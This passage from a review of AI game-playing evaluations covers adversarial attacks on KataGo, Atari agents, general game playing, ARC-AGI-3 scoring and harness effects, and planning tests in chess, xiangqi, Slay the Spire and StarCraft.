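An agent can also fail badly without any change to the rules. The program KataGo is far better than any human at Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, the adversary, trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up which moves KataGo's network favored in any position. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

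The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In the typical game, KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's, and KataGo fails to protect the ring before the adversary captures all of it. Searching more positions helped KataGo only a little, as the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

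The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. An Elo rating can't represent this cycle because it gives each player a single strength. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against ordinary opponents, who had no reason to steer the game towards those positions.

Any beginner can learn to avoid the trap, so one might expect a defence to be easy. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

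- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 92% of games, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds of training against each other. A new adversary then beat the final program in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the program had.
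- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, a vision transformer, in case the design was to blame. The same kind of attack beat it.

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary from the last of the nine rounds won 90% of its games, but only 42% when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, since a program that practises against itself may never encounter such odd tactics.

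How much this matters for risk depends on who needs the system to be reliable. A company that uses an AI system to catch attackers has to worry about a single trick that always defeats it. Someone who wants to misuse a system may be satisfied with its average performance, and KataGo would still easily beat almost anyone who didn't know the ring trick. Gross failures of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a capable system is harmless.

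### From many games to general ability

Inferring "generally capable" from "superhuman on 57 games" means assuming that the games cover a wide enough range of tasks, that the scores come from the skills the games seem to need, that a single agent has all of these skills, and that it would keep them if the task changed. The critics above cast partial doubt on most of these assumptions, and the single-agent assumption is false for the famous results.

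DQN, Agent57 and MuZero are algorithms that trained a separate network for each game, so a network trained on Pong had learned nothing about Breakout. MuZero's median of 2,041% is taken across 57 agents with one score each, and it describes the training method rather than any single agent.

That method is still impressive because, given a simulator and a numerical score, the same code can produce a strong player for almost any Atari game. But it needs a huge amount of practice. According to Aitchison and colleagues, Agent57 trained on 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of play at normal speed. It would do very badly on a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little practice a system needs to learn something new. Money is less of an obstacle, since the same researchers estimate that repeating the full Agent57 run would cost between $31,000 and $110,000.

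The Atari results are relevant to assessing the risk from harmful tasks that somebody could simulate cheaply and score automatically, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks that an agent would have to get right without practicing them thousands of times.

### One pretrained model for every game

A pretrained language model doesn't need separate training for each game, since the same network plays them all. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results, from November 2026. It tested models that accept images on 20 fast Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game. The harness supplies written instructions, the current screen and a selection of earlier moments from the run. The model then chooses up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model reasons, so slow reasoning is not a disadvantage.

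Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among the general models, and random play came near the bottom. For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could also run specialist agents that other researchers had trained on that game alone, and these came first on 14. Sticky actions were off, which probably favored the specialists if it had any effect on the ranking, but the overall pattern is still clear. The single agent that the older argument lacked now exists, but its play in these tests was mediocre.

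The causes of GPT-5.4's mistakes are more useful to know than its rank. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 turns in which GPT-5.4 had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 had misjudged where things were or how they were moving in 66 of them, and had understood the situation but planned badly in only 15. Results were similar on separate multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right about what was on the screen and where, but was right about movement only 60% to 69% of the time. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

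A low Atari score is weak evidence of poor planning, because the model may have trouble seeing the game. But vision may not fully explain low scores. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) described the games in words, and the small open models it tested still played far worse than people.

The harness mattered here too. In the later part of Breakout, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing on 49% of turns when it received the complete record of its run, but on less than 1% when it received the short selection of earlier moments.

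The tested models were several releases old when the results came out, so the weakness may have shrunk since. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93% of the questions about movement correctly, compared with 74% for the best of the tested models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol served only as a judge, and answering questions about a moving ball is easier than hitting the ball in a game.

If a newer model does master the whole suite, the result will need checking, because people have written about Breakout and Pac-Man for more than forty years and a language model has probably read plenty of advice on how to play them. Blüml and colleagues' altered games would be a good test of how far the model's skill extends beyond that advice. In their version of Freeway with stopped cars, for example, a model that understands the game should do even better than in the original.

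## General ability in unfamiliar games: from general game playing to ARC-AGI-3

A language model can't have read strategy advice for a game that nobody has seen before. Researchers began testing programs on unseen games long before this was a concern, because they wanted to separate a program's skill from its programmers' skill. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion but couldn't play checkers, and its programmers had done much of the thinking about chess in advance. Michael Genesereth, Nathaniel Love and Barney Pell described the first large competition using unseen games in "General Game Playing" (2005). In general game playing, the programmers don't know which game is coming. Their program receives the rules when the match begins and has a short time to study them before playing.

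The rules are written in a formal logic called Game Description Language. A description gives the starting position, the legal moves in any position, the effect of each move, the conditions that end the game and the payoff for each player. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one rule allows a player to mark a blank cell on their turn. The organizers scrambled the vocabulary so that a program couldn't guess what a piece was for from a word like "king". The early games had no dice or hidden cards.

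The first winners tried to work out from the rules what a good position looked like. CadiaPlayer, a program by Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson, won in 2007 and 2008 with a method that needs no such judgment. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search plays out thousands of imaginary games and counts how each option turned out. Near the current position it picks moves using the counts so far, and beyond that it moves more or less at random until the game ends. It picks the move with the highest value of

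average result + C × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of imaginary games that have reached the position, n is the number that tried this move, and C controls how much the program explores. Suppose 100 games have reached a position. Move A has had 80 tries and averages 0.6, while move B has had 20 and averages 0.5. With C = 1, A gets 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B gets 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries B next, although A looks better so far, because it knows less about B.

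The method succeeded because it needs only rules that a computer can run and enough speed to run them many times. Later entrants improved a good deal just by translating the rules into a form that ran faster.

CadiaPlayer could immediately play any game written in the game description language, which none of the trained Atari agents could do. But it couldn't play without the rules, which gave it a perfect simulator of each game. Its wins were therefore evidence of general skill at searching through known consequences, but not of an ability to find out what its actions did, which is most of the difficulty in an unfamiliar environment.

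### Defining general intelligence

Raji and colleagues objected that nobody can list everything a general test should sample. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed such a list in "Universal Intelligence" (2007), and it consists of every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another has 1/1,024 of its weight.

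Nobody can calculate this number, because no program can find K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an awkward choice of language can give almost any agent a high or low score, so the formula doesn't determine which of two agents is smarter. It is more useful for showing what a suite of games leaves out.

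Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a practical version in "Measuring Intelligence through Games" (2011). They proposed writing a language for describing games, generating many games from it, and testing agents on a sample. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition later did something similar with arcade games. In its original form, agents didn't see the rules but could try moves in a simulator, and variants of tree search did well there too. GVGAI-LLM (2025) turned these games into text for language models, which made frequent spatial errors.

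gg-bench (2025) went further and had a language model invent the games and write their code. The models under test then played against programs that had practiced each game against themselves. The reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, won 31% to 36% of their games. Generated games are cheap and hard to memorize, though a language model may mostly invent variations on games it has read about.

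François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that measuring skill was the wrong approach. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, taking account of what a system already knows as well as how much it practices. Without its weights and averages, his formula for reaching a given level of skill on a task is roughly

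efficiency = generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Agent57's 47 years of play per Atari game would make the denominator of this fraction very large.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, used small puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. It and its successor lasted for several years, but keeping the test puzzles hidden didn't protect them completely, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard color code in its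 reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned it.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. It consists of short games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo, or click a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

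ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide the game rules that CadiaPlayer depended on, so a player has to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the guessing "goal-setting" and treats it as a sign of autonomy. That seems too strong, because a designer has already set the goal and the player only has to discover it.

The designers kept to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, and used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike.

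The ARC Prize Foundation also tried to prevent blind search from solving the games. Before the launch, it ran a competition on six preview games, three of them hidden. The winning entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. The Foundation found that random search could beat some of these games without any reasoning. The final games were meant to be hard enough that random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the opening tutorial level.

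ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The 25 public ones are for demonstration, and another 55 are for testing commercial models, whose developers promise not to keep the data. The ARC Prize Foundation reserves the last 55 for its prize competition.

### The human baseline and the scoring rule

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Each person got one attempt per game, and about ten people tried each game. Participants earned a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved. A game qualified if at least two people finished all its levels.

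The launch announcement put humans at 100%, meaning that every game was beaten by some people, not that a typical person can beat them all. In the public-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

A model's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. The score for the level is then

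level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous for such inefficient play. In the Foundation's example, a model takes 100 actions where a person took 10, and scores 1%. That would rarely happen in official tests, because a run stops once the model has used about five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finishes a level just before that cutoff scores about 4%.

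Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a model matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and one and a half times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 44%, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.44) / 15 ≈ 19%

A model that finishes a level faster than people can score above 100% on it, up to 115% according to the paper's text, though the paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. This extra credit can make up for a slow level, but the model's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. In the example above, that limit is 6/15, or 40%.

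The Foundation loosened the rule in April 2026. The original version compared models with the second-best human on each level, and on at least one level an unlucky early choice made that person's result impossible to match. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The rule puts Chollet's idea into practice, but it leaves out a large part of it by counting only experience inside the game and not earlier experience, such as the text a model was trained on. It also doesn't count thinking. A model may reason between moves for as long as its budget allows, while a person with a 20-minute limit has good reason to press a key and see what happens.

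### Below 1%, and the failures behind it

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the frontier models with 0.50% on the hidden games, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The next releases, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, both below Opus 4.6. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff examined 160 recordings of these two models. They wrote out a solution for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

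In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it should point the container and dip it to copy a target pattern.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout and spent its actions testing that theory. Beating a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of a seven-level game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets until the run ended. It scored 2.04% on the game, where a perfect first level alone would have earned 3.6%.

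The two models failed in different ways that their scores don't show. Opus quickly settled on a theory and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 sometimes named the right idea but switched to another before acting on it. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker because its official runs didn't reveal its reasoning, so the Foundation had to use separate runs that prompted it to explain itself.

These results partly reflect how models learn, but they are also partly due to the harness.

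### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games in July 2026, although it had finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone. OpenAI investigated and explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

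OpenAI changed two settings so that one kept the reasoning and the other, compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. After these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same public games.

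This makes the earlier diagnosis harder to interpret. Failing to carry a lesson from one level to the next is a serious weakness if the model can remember its earlier reasoning, but it is much less surprising if the software keeps erasing that reasoning. Nobody seems to have repeated the study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with their reasoning preserved, so it isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the models themselves.

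The Foundation had good reason to use a plain harness. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model search its history with code. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without it. The Duke team had developed the harness on three public games, and the Foundation concluded that scores achieved with such tools mostly reflect the cleverness of the people who build them.

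Public scores illustrate the danger. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% in July. That is a high score for models that were far behind on the official test, but the games were public, and when a game went badly the researchers reran it with the stronger model and kept the better result.

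Keeping a model's reasoning is a different sort of help because it gives the model no advice about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers state the settings and the cost. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less even.

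### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
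|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes little difference with the adapter, and the small differences are probably noise, since the Foundation runs each test once. It makes a large difference with the standard harness, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply instead, which this harness can preserve.

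At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who gave up on a level, so they don't make the comparison easier for Astra. The Foundation found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or understands it and then plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that models would eventually solve the games but need far more exploration than people.

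The recordings partly show how Astra did this. It wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a separate test where it could run code, it also wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and then a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. The Foundation credits the results of that test to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no computer they could program.

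Astra learned these games in fewer actions than people do, but it was much more expensive. The best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Prices fall quickly, so the gap reflects 2026 prices more than the method.

### Who gets the credit for the difference

Astra's best scores under the two harnesses are 37 points apart. The adapter supplied nothing about the games and only returned the model's own earlier thinking, so the credit for solving them seems to belong to the model. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers remembered their own earlier thinking.

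The standard score still reflects a model's ability to write notes good enough to work from after losing everything else. The Foundation holds that a future general intelligence should be able to do this. As with note-taking in EBR-bench, the choice depends on whether "learning a new game" includes coping with a poor memory.

For dangerous capabilities, the adapter score is the better guide, since anyone misusing a model can usually turn on the same settings. Sol's official 7.8% understated its ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings and was a poor basis for predicting Astra's result two months later. The settings don't explain the whole rise, however. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning preserved, and Astra comfortably beat that on the hidden games under the standard harness, so most of the improvement probably came from the model.

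One drawback of the adapter is that the Foundation's staff can't follow the private reasoning it carries from turn to turn, the way they had tried to with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. They can still replay every move and read the visible notes.

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the perfect score to the Provider Adapter and puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% with the standard harness. Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2%. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the harness, so a ranking that doesn't name the harness is of little use.

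Cheaper models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. The listing doesn't specify whether the two models ran under similar harnesses. If they did, these results are good evidence that exploring an unknown game requires an ability that solving static puzzles does not.

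### Limits of the result

The Foundation called Astra's performance a major milestone and a step towards generalization, but it declined to call Astra a general intelligence because the real world is more complicated and open-ended than the games. The games have a narrow format and fixed rules, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. The Foundation is planning a successor benchmark for early 2027 that will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

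The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so a perfect score is weak evidence about an AI's ability to complete projects that take days. They also give the player no one to deceive, so they provide no evidence about deception.

Leakage is harder to rule out. The Foundation has to send its hidden games to the companies whose models it tests, and it acknowledges that some may leak over time. It watches for this by comparing scores on the public and hidden games, but its technical paper describes the public games as easier, while its testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones fit the paper's description better, although Sol may also have seen the public games in training. Until the Foundation resolves this contradiction, a gap between the two scores is difficult to interpret.

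A developer could also train a model on its own imitations of the benchmark's games, without seeing any of the hidden ones. The Foundation worries about this and tries to discount systems prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. Such preparation can raise scores a lot. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, but it doesn't suggest that Tufa's system is more generally capable than Astra.

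## Planning

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on exploring and finding the goal as well as on planning. Chess tests planning more directly, because the rules and the goal are known from the start.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them. A planner needs some model of what each action would do and some way to judge the results. For a game like chess, with two players and nothing hidden, the idea fits on one line:

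value of a position = max over own moves ( min over the opponent's replies ( value of the position that follows ) )

Minimax search takes the maximum over the player's moves because the player will choose the best one, and the minimum over the opponent's replies because the opponent will choose the one that hurts the player most. Anyone who could follow every line of play to the end this way would play perfectly, but people and programs stop after some number of moves and estimate how good the position is.

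### Four ways to find the same move

White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on b3 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White moves the rook to e8, which is checkmate. The rook attacks along the back row, Black's pawns block the king's escape, and the bishop can't capture the rook or block its attack.

Players could arrive at this move by very different routes:

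- Recalled strategy: the player recognizes the back-rank mate, a standard pattern in beginners' books, and plays the move that goes with it.
- Trained reaction: a neural network that has learned from millions of games picks the move at a glance, because moves like it won in training.
- Outside search: a language model sends the position to a chess engine such as Stockfish and repeats the answer.
- Planning: the player imagines the rook on e8, goes through Black's possible replies and finds that none of them helps.

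Two small changes distinguish most of these. In the first, the bishop starts on a4 instead of b3, so it can capture the rook on e8. In the second, the bishop stays on b3, but a new rule lets kings move two squares along a row, so the Black king can capture the rook. Either change turns White's winning move into a blunder. A simpler check is to disconnect any outside program and leave the position unchanged.

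| How the player chooses | Bishop on a4 | Kings can move two squares | Outside program disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled strategy | Loses the rook | Loses the rook | Still mates |
| Trained reaction | Keeps the rook | Loses the rook | Still mates |
| Outside search | Keeps the rook | Loses the rook, unless somebody reprograms the engine | Has no move to repeat |
| Planning | Keeps the rook | Keeps the rook | Still mates |

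The trained network copes with the bishop because its training included bishops on every diagonal, but nobody can tell it about a new rule.

Real systems don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Leela Chess Zero's network plays at a nearly superhuman level without any search. In "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues could often identify, from the internal state of one such network, the move it would favor two turns later. This information also affected the move it chose. A trained reaction can therefore contain some planning. A player may also recall a promising move and then check it, as good human players do. The useful question about a game result is usually how much it depended on predicting and comparing consequences.

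### Language models at chess

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on positions they cannot have memorized, though they may still recognize familiar patterns. Epoch had a chess engine play games that began with six random moves by each side, then kept 100 positions with a single best move that the engine had missed when playing at reduced strength, excluding obvious captures. In December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players later tried 20 puzzles each, and the top two got 75%. Epoch thinks the puzzles "plausibly" measure planning. That caution seems about right, because the test grades only the first move.

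Whole games give a better idea of strength. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on the Lichess scale, after 32 games each. The median FIDE Master, whose title is two steps below grandmaster, is rated 2470.

The same paper asked the models to predict how play would continue, and counted a move as a mistake if the move lowered the expected win rate by at least 10%. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's first move avoided a mistake 89% of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 63% of the time. In about a quarter of the positions, Gemini chose a sound move but predicted a flawed continuation. Some of those flaws may have come too late in the line to matter. Even so, Gemini's performance looks more like good judgment about moves than accurate prediction of what follows from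 them.

Fluent explanations are poor evidence of planning. QUEEN, the paper's own model, explains its moves in ordinary English, but much of its skill comes from a Leela chess network built into it. An early version was rated 1782. When the researchers replaced the chess network with a plain list of the pieces on the board, the rating fell to 514, the same rating as a model that lost all 32 of its games. Kelly's observation that Gemini 3 models reason about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety calls for similar caution, because chess books are full of those phrases and a model can write them without basing its choice of move on them.

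*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where models win and lose their games. Ten of the leading models of February 2026 each played 40 games against each of the others. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an Elo rating of 1325, GPT-5.2 with 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236. By the Elo formula, Gemini should score about 90% against GPT-5.2.

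Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then used Stockfish to estimate each side's chances throughout the games. The models were about even in the opening, and gaps appeared in the middlegame, as one would expect if they could all reproduce the standard openings but had to work out later moves. All of them tended to play the Sicilian Defense, so the researchers also ran games from 20 other common openings, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

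The middlegame gap could mean that the stronger models plan better, have better trained reactions, or keep better track of the pieces. The weaker models made more illegal moves as the games went on, so losing track of the board was at least part of their problem.

### XiangqiBench: a good first move and a won game

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested whether models could carry a plan through. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, uses Chinese chess, a relative of chess with its own pieces and board. The benchmark has 119 endgames, taken from classical treatises, in which Red moves first and can force checkmate. The typical position has 14 pieces and a mate in nine plies (single moves by one side), so Red has to find five moves. Pikafish, a strong engine, plays the defense.

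Twelve models played every position three times under each of two setups, for 8,568 games in all. In the main setup, the model saw the board and the legal moves at every turn. It could also use a tool to try out a line of up to eight plies on a copy of the board. The tool only checked that the moves were legal, so the model had to do any searching itself, supplying the opponent's replies as well as its own moves.

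In the main setup, the models began with the engine's preferred move in 26.1% of games, compared with 3.3% for random choice. They won 13.9% of the games that began this way and almost always lost the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, starting correctly in 45.1% of its games and winning 22.1%. GPT-5.5 started correctly nearly as often, in 42.9%, but won only 9%.

A little arithmetic shows how a decent player can lose this often. After the right first move in a nine-ply mate, Red still has four moves to find. If the chance of finding each is p, then winning 13.9% of the time means

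p⁴ = 0.139, so p ≈ 0.61

A player who chooses the right move 61% of the time would score respectably on a puzzle test but lose six in seven of these games. The actual results were less regular than this calculation suggests, because each model's wins were concentrated on certain positions. But longer mates were much harder, as expected, with the models' average success falling from 11.1% on five-ply mates to 1.8% on eleven-ply mates.

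The positions come from published treatises, so the models' training data may have included the solutions, even though the prompts left them out. Recall may therefore have helped the models with the first moves. Playing out the win from memory is harder, because the engine may choose a defense that the treatise doesn't cover.

The practice lines are the most direct evidence here of how the models planned. About a third of them stopped at an illegal move. Single moves were legal 96% of the time, but lines of five to eight plies were legal only 37% of the time. When a model tried a legal line and then played its first move in the game, in 49.3% of cases the engine gave a different reply from the one the model had assumed. This isn't an error rate, because some of the assumed replies were probably just as good as the engine's.

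Without the tool for testing consequences, GPT-5.5's win rate on positions the models had already solved at least once fell from 39.7% to 25.4%, and Gemini's fell from 48.3% to 33.3%, although Gemini's drop could be chance. This is better evidence of planning than any of the win rates alone, because it comes from changing how the models worked. If they had relied only on recall or trained reaction, losing the tool shouldn't have lowered their win rates.

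The benchmark had some faults. Pikafish couldn't load two of the positions, so a simpler program defended them, and those two account for 39 of the 178 wins in the main setup. A bug also made the benchmark report after every move that neither side was in check, which could mislead models trying to deliver checkmate. Chai and colleagues corrected this for the comparison with and without the tool, but not for the main results. In the other setup, which hid the board after the first turn, win rates fell by more than half. But its prompt described the normal starting position instead of the endgame on the board, and many of the illegal first moves would have been legal from the starting position.

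How reassuring the low scores are depends on how many attempts a system gets. Gemini won 46 of the 119 positions at least once in three tries, but only seven of them all three times. The higher figure is relevant if someone can fail unnoticed and try again, while the 22% win rate for a single attempt is relevant if the first failure would expose them. These models also predate GPT-6 Astra, and the same generation's ARC-AGI-3 scores were out of date within months.

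### SpireClimb: winning at Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a single-player video game in which the player fights a series of monsters with a deck of cards and adds cards along the way. A card that helps in the next fight can make the deck worse later, but losing one fight ends the run. A good player therefore has to weigh short-term consequences against long-term ones.

In Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, models play Slay the Spire by looking at the screen and clicking. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier, but by October 2026 were winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. According to Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the easiest setting, and at the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17%, and the other models almost none. The best human players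 win about 85% at the hardest setting.

Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so a model may play it partly from recall rather than by planning. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found in March that Claude Opus 4.6 could write a mostly playable, somewhat broken text version of the game. A model that can rebuild much of a game probably also knows a good deal about how to play it.

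Epoch checked this with the sequel, which came out in 2026 and about which models have learned less. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the two win rates aren't directly comparable, but each can be roughly compared with that of top human players, who win about 95% of runs in the sequel. Astra won about a fifth as often as top players in the original and over a third as often in the sequel. If its success had come mainly from memorized advice about the original, it should have done worse relative to them in the sequel. However, the two games share a lot, so advice about the original may still help with the sequel.

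A win rate reveals little about how a player wins. In *Amber Eye*, the developer 8e9f describes an engine that won 90 of 100 runs at a very hard setting with one of the game's characters. It learned by playing 13.8 million games over about a month on a desktop computer, and it examines up to 262,000 positions before each move, far more than any language model does. Amber Eye combines trained reactions with extensive planning, whereas Astra had a broad knowledge of games and probably planned much less. A sharper test for language models would change what some popular cards do, announce the changes, and check whether the models stop choosing those cards when they no longer help.

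### StarSkirmish: when the model writes the player

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each language model one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft in the model's place. The model could compile its bot, run practice games and read reports on what had happened. The bot as it stood when the hour ended then played against ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. Each model did this five times.

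GPT-6 Astra came first in October 2026, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. A month earlier, in the first version of the test, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) had found Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 about level. That version put every model in the same harness at a lower reasoning setting and scored them differently, so it's hard to tell which change separated Astra from Opus 5.5.

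A win by one of these bots reflects the planning the model did during the hour and any planning the bot did during the match. A bot may follow fixed rules, such as attacking once it has twelve soldiers, which involves no planning during the match. Another may predict how a battle would go before joining it. That ability would be partly other people's work, since the models start with a combat simulator and the source code of the demonstration bots. Only reading a bot's code can settle how it chooses its actions.

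The hour of work is more informative about the model. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how much it practiced against the seven strongest bots. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early, while their own bots were still losing. This is a sensible plan because defeats show what to fix, and some of the weaker models rarely or never did it. However, the comparison includes only nine models, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored well while practicing almost entirely against weaker opponents. The scores also correlate with results on olympiad programming problems, so skill at writing C++ explains part of the ranking.

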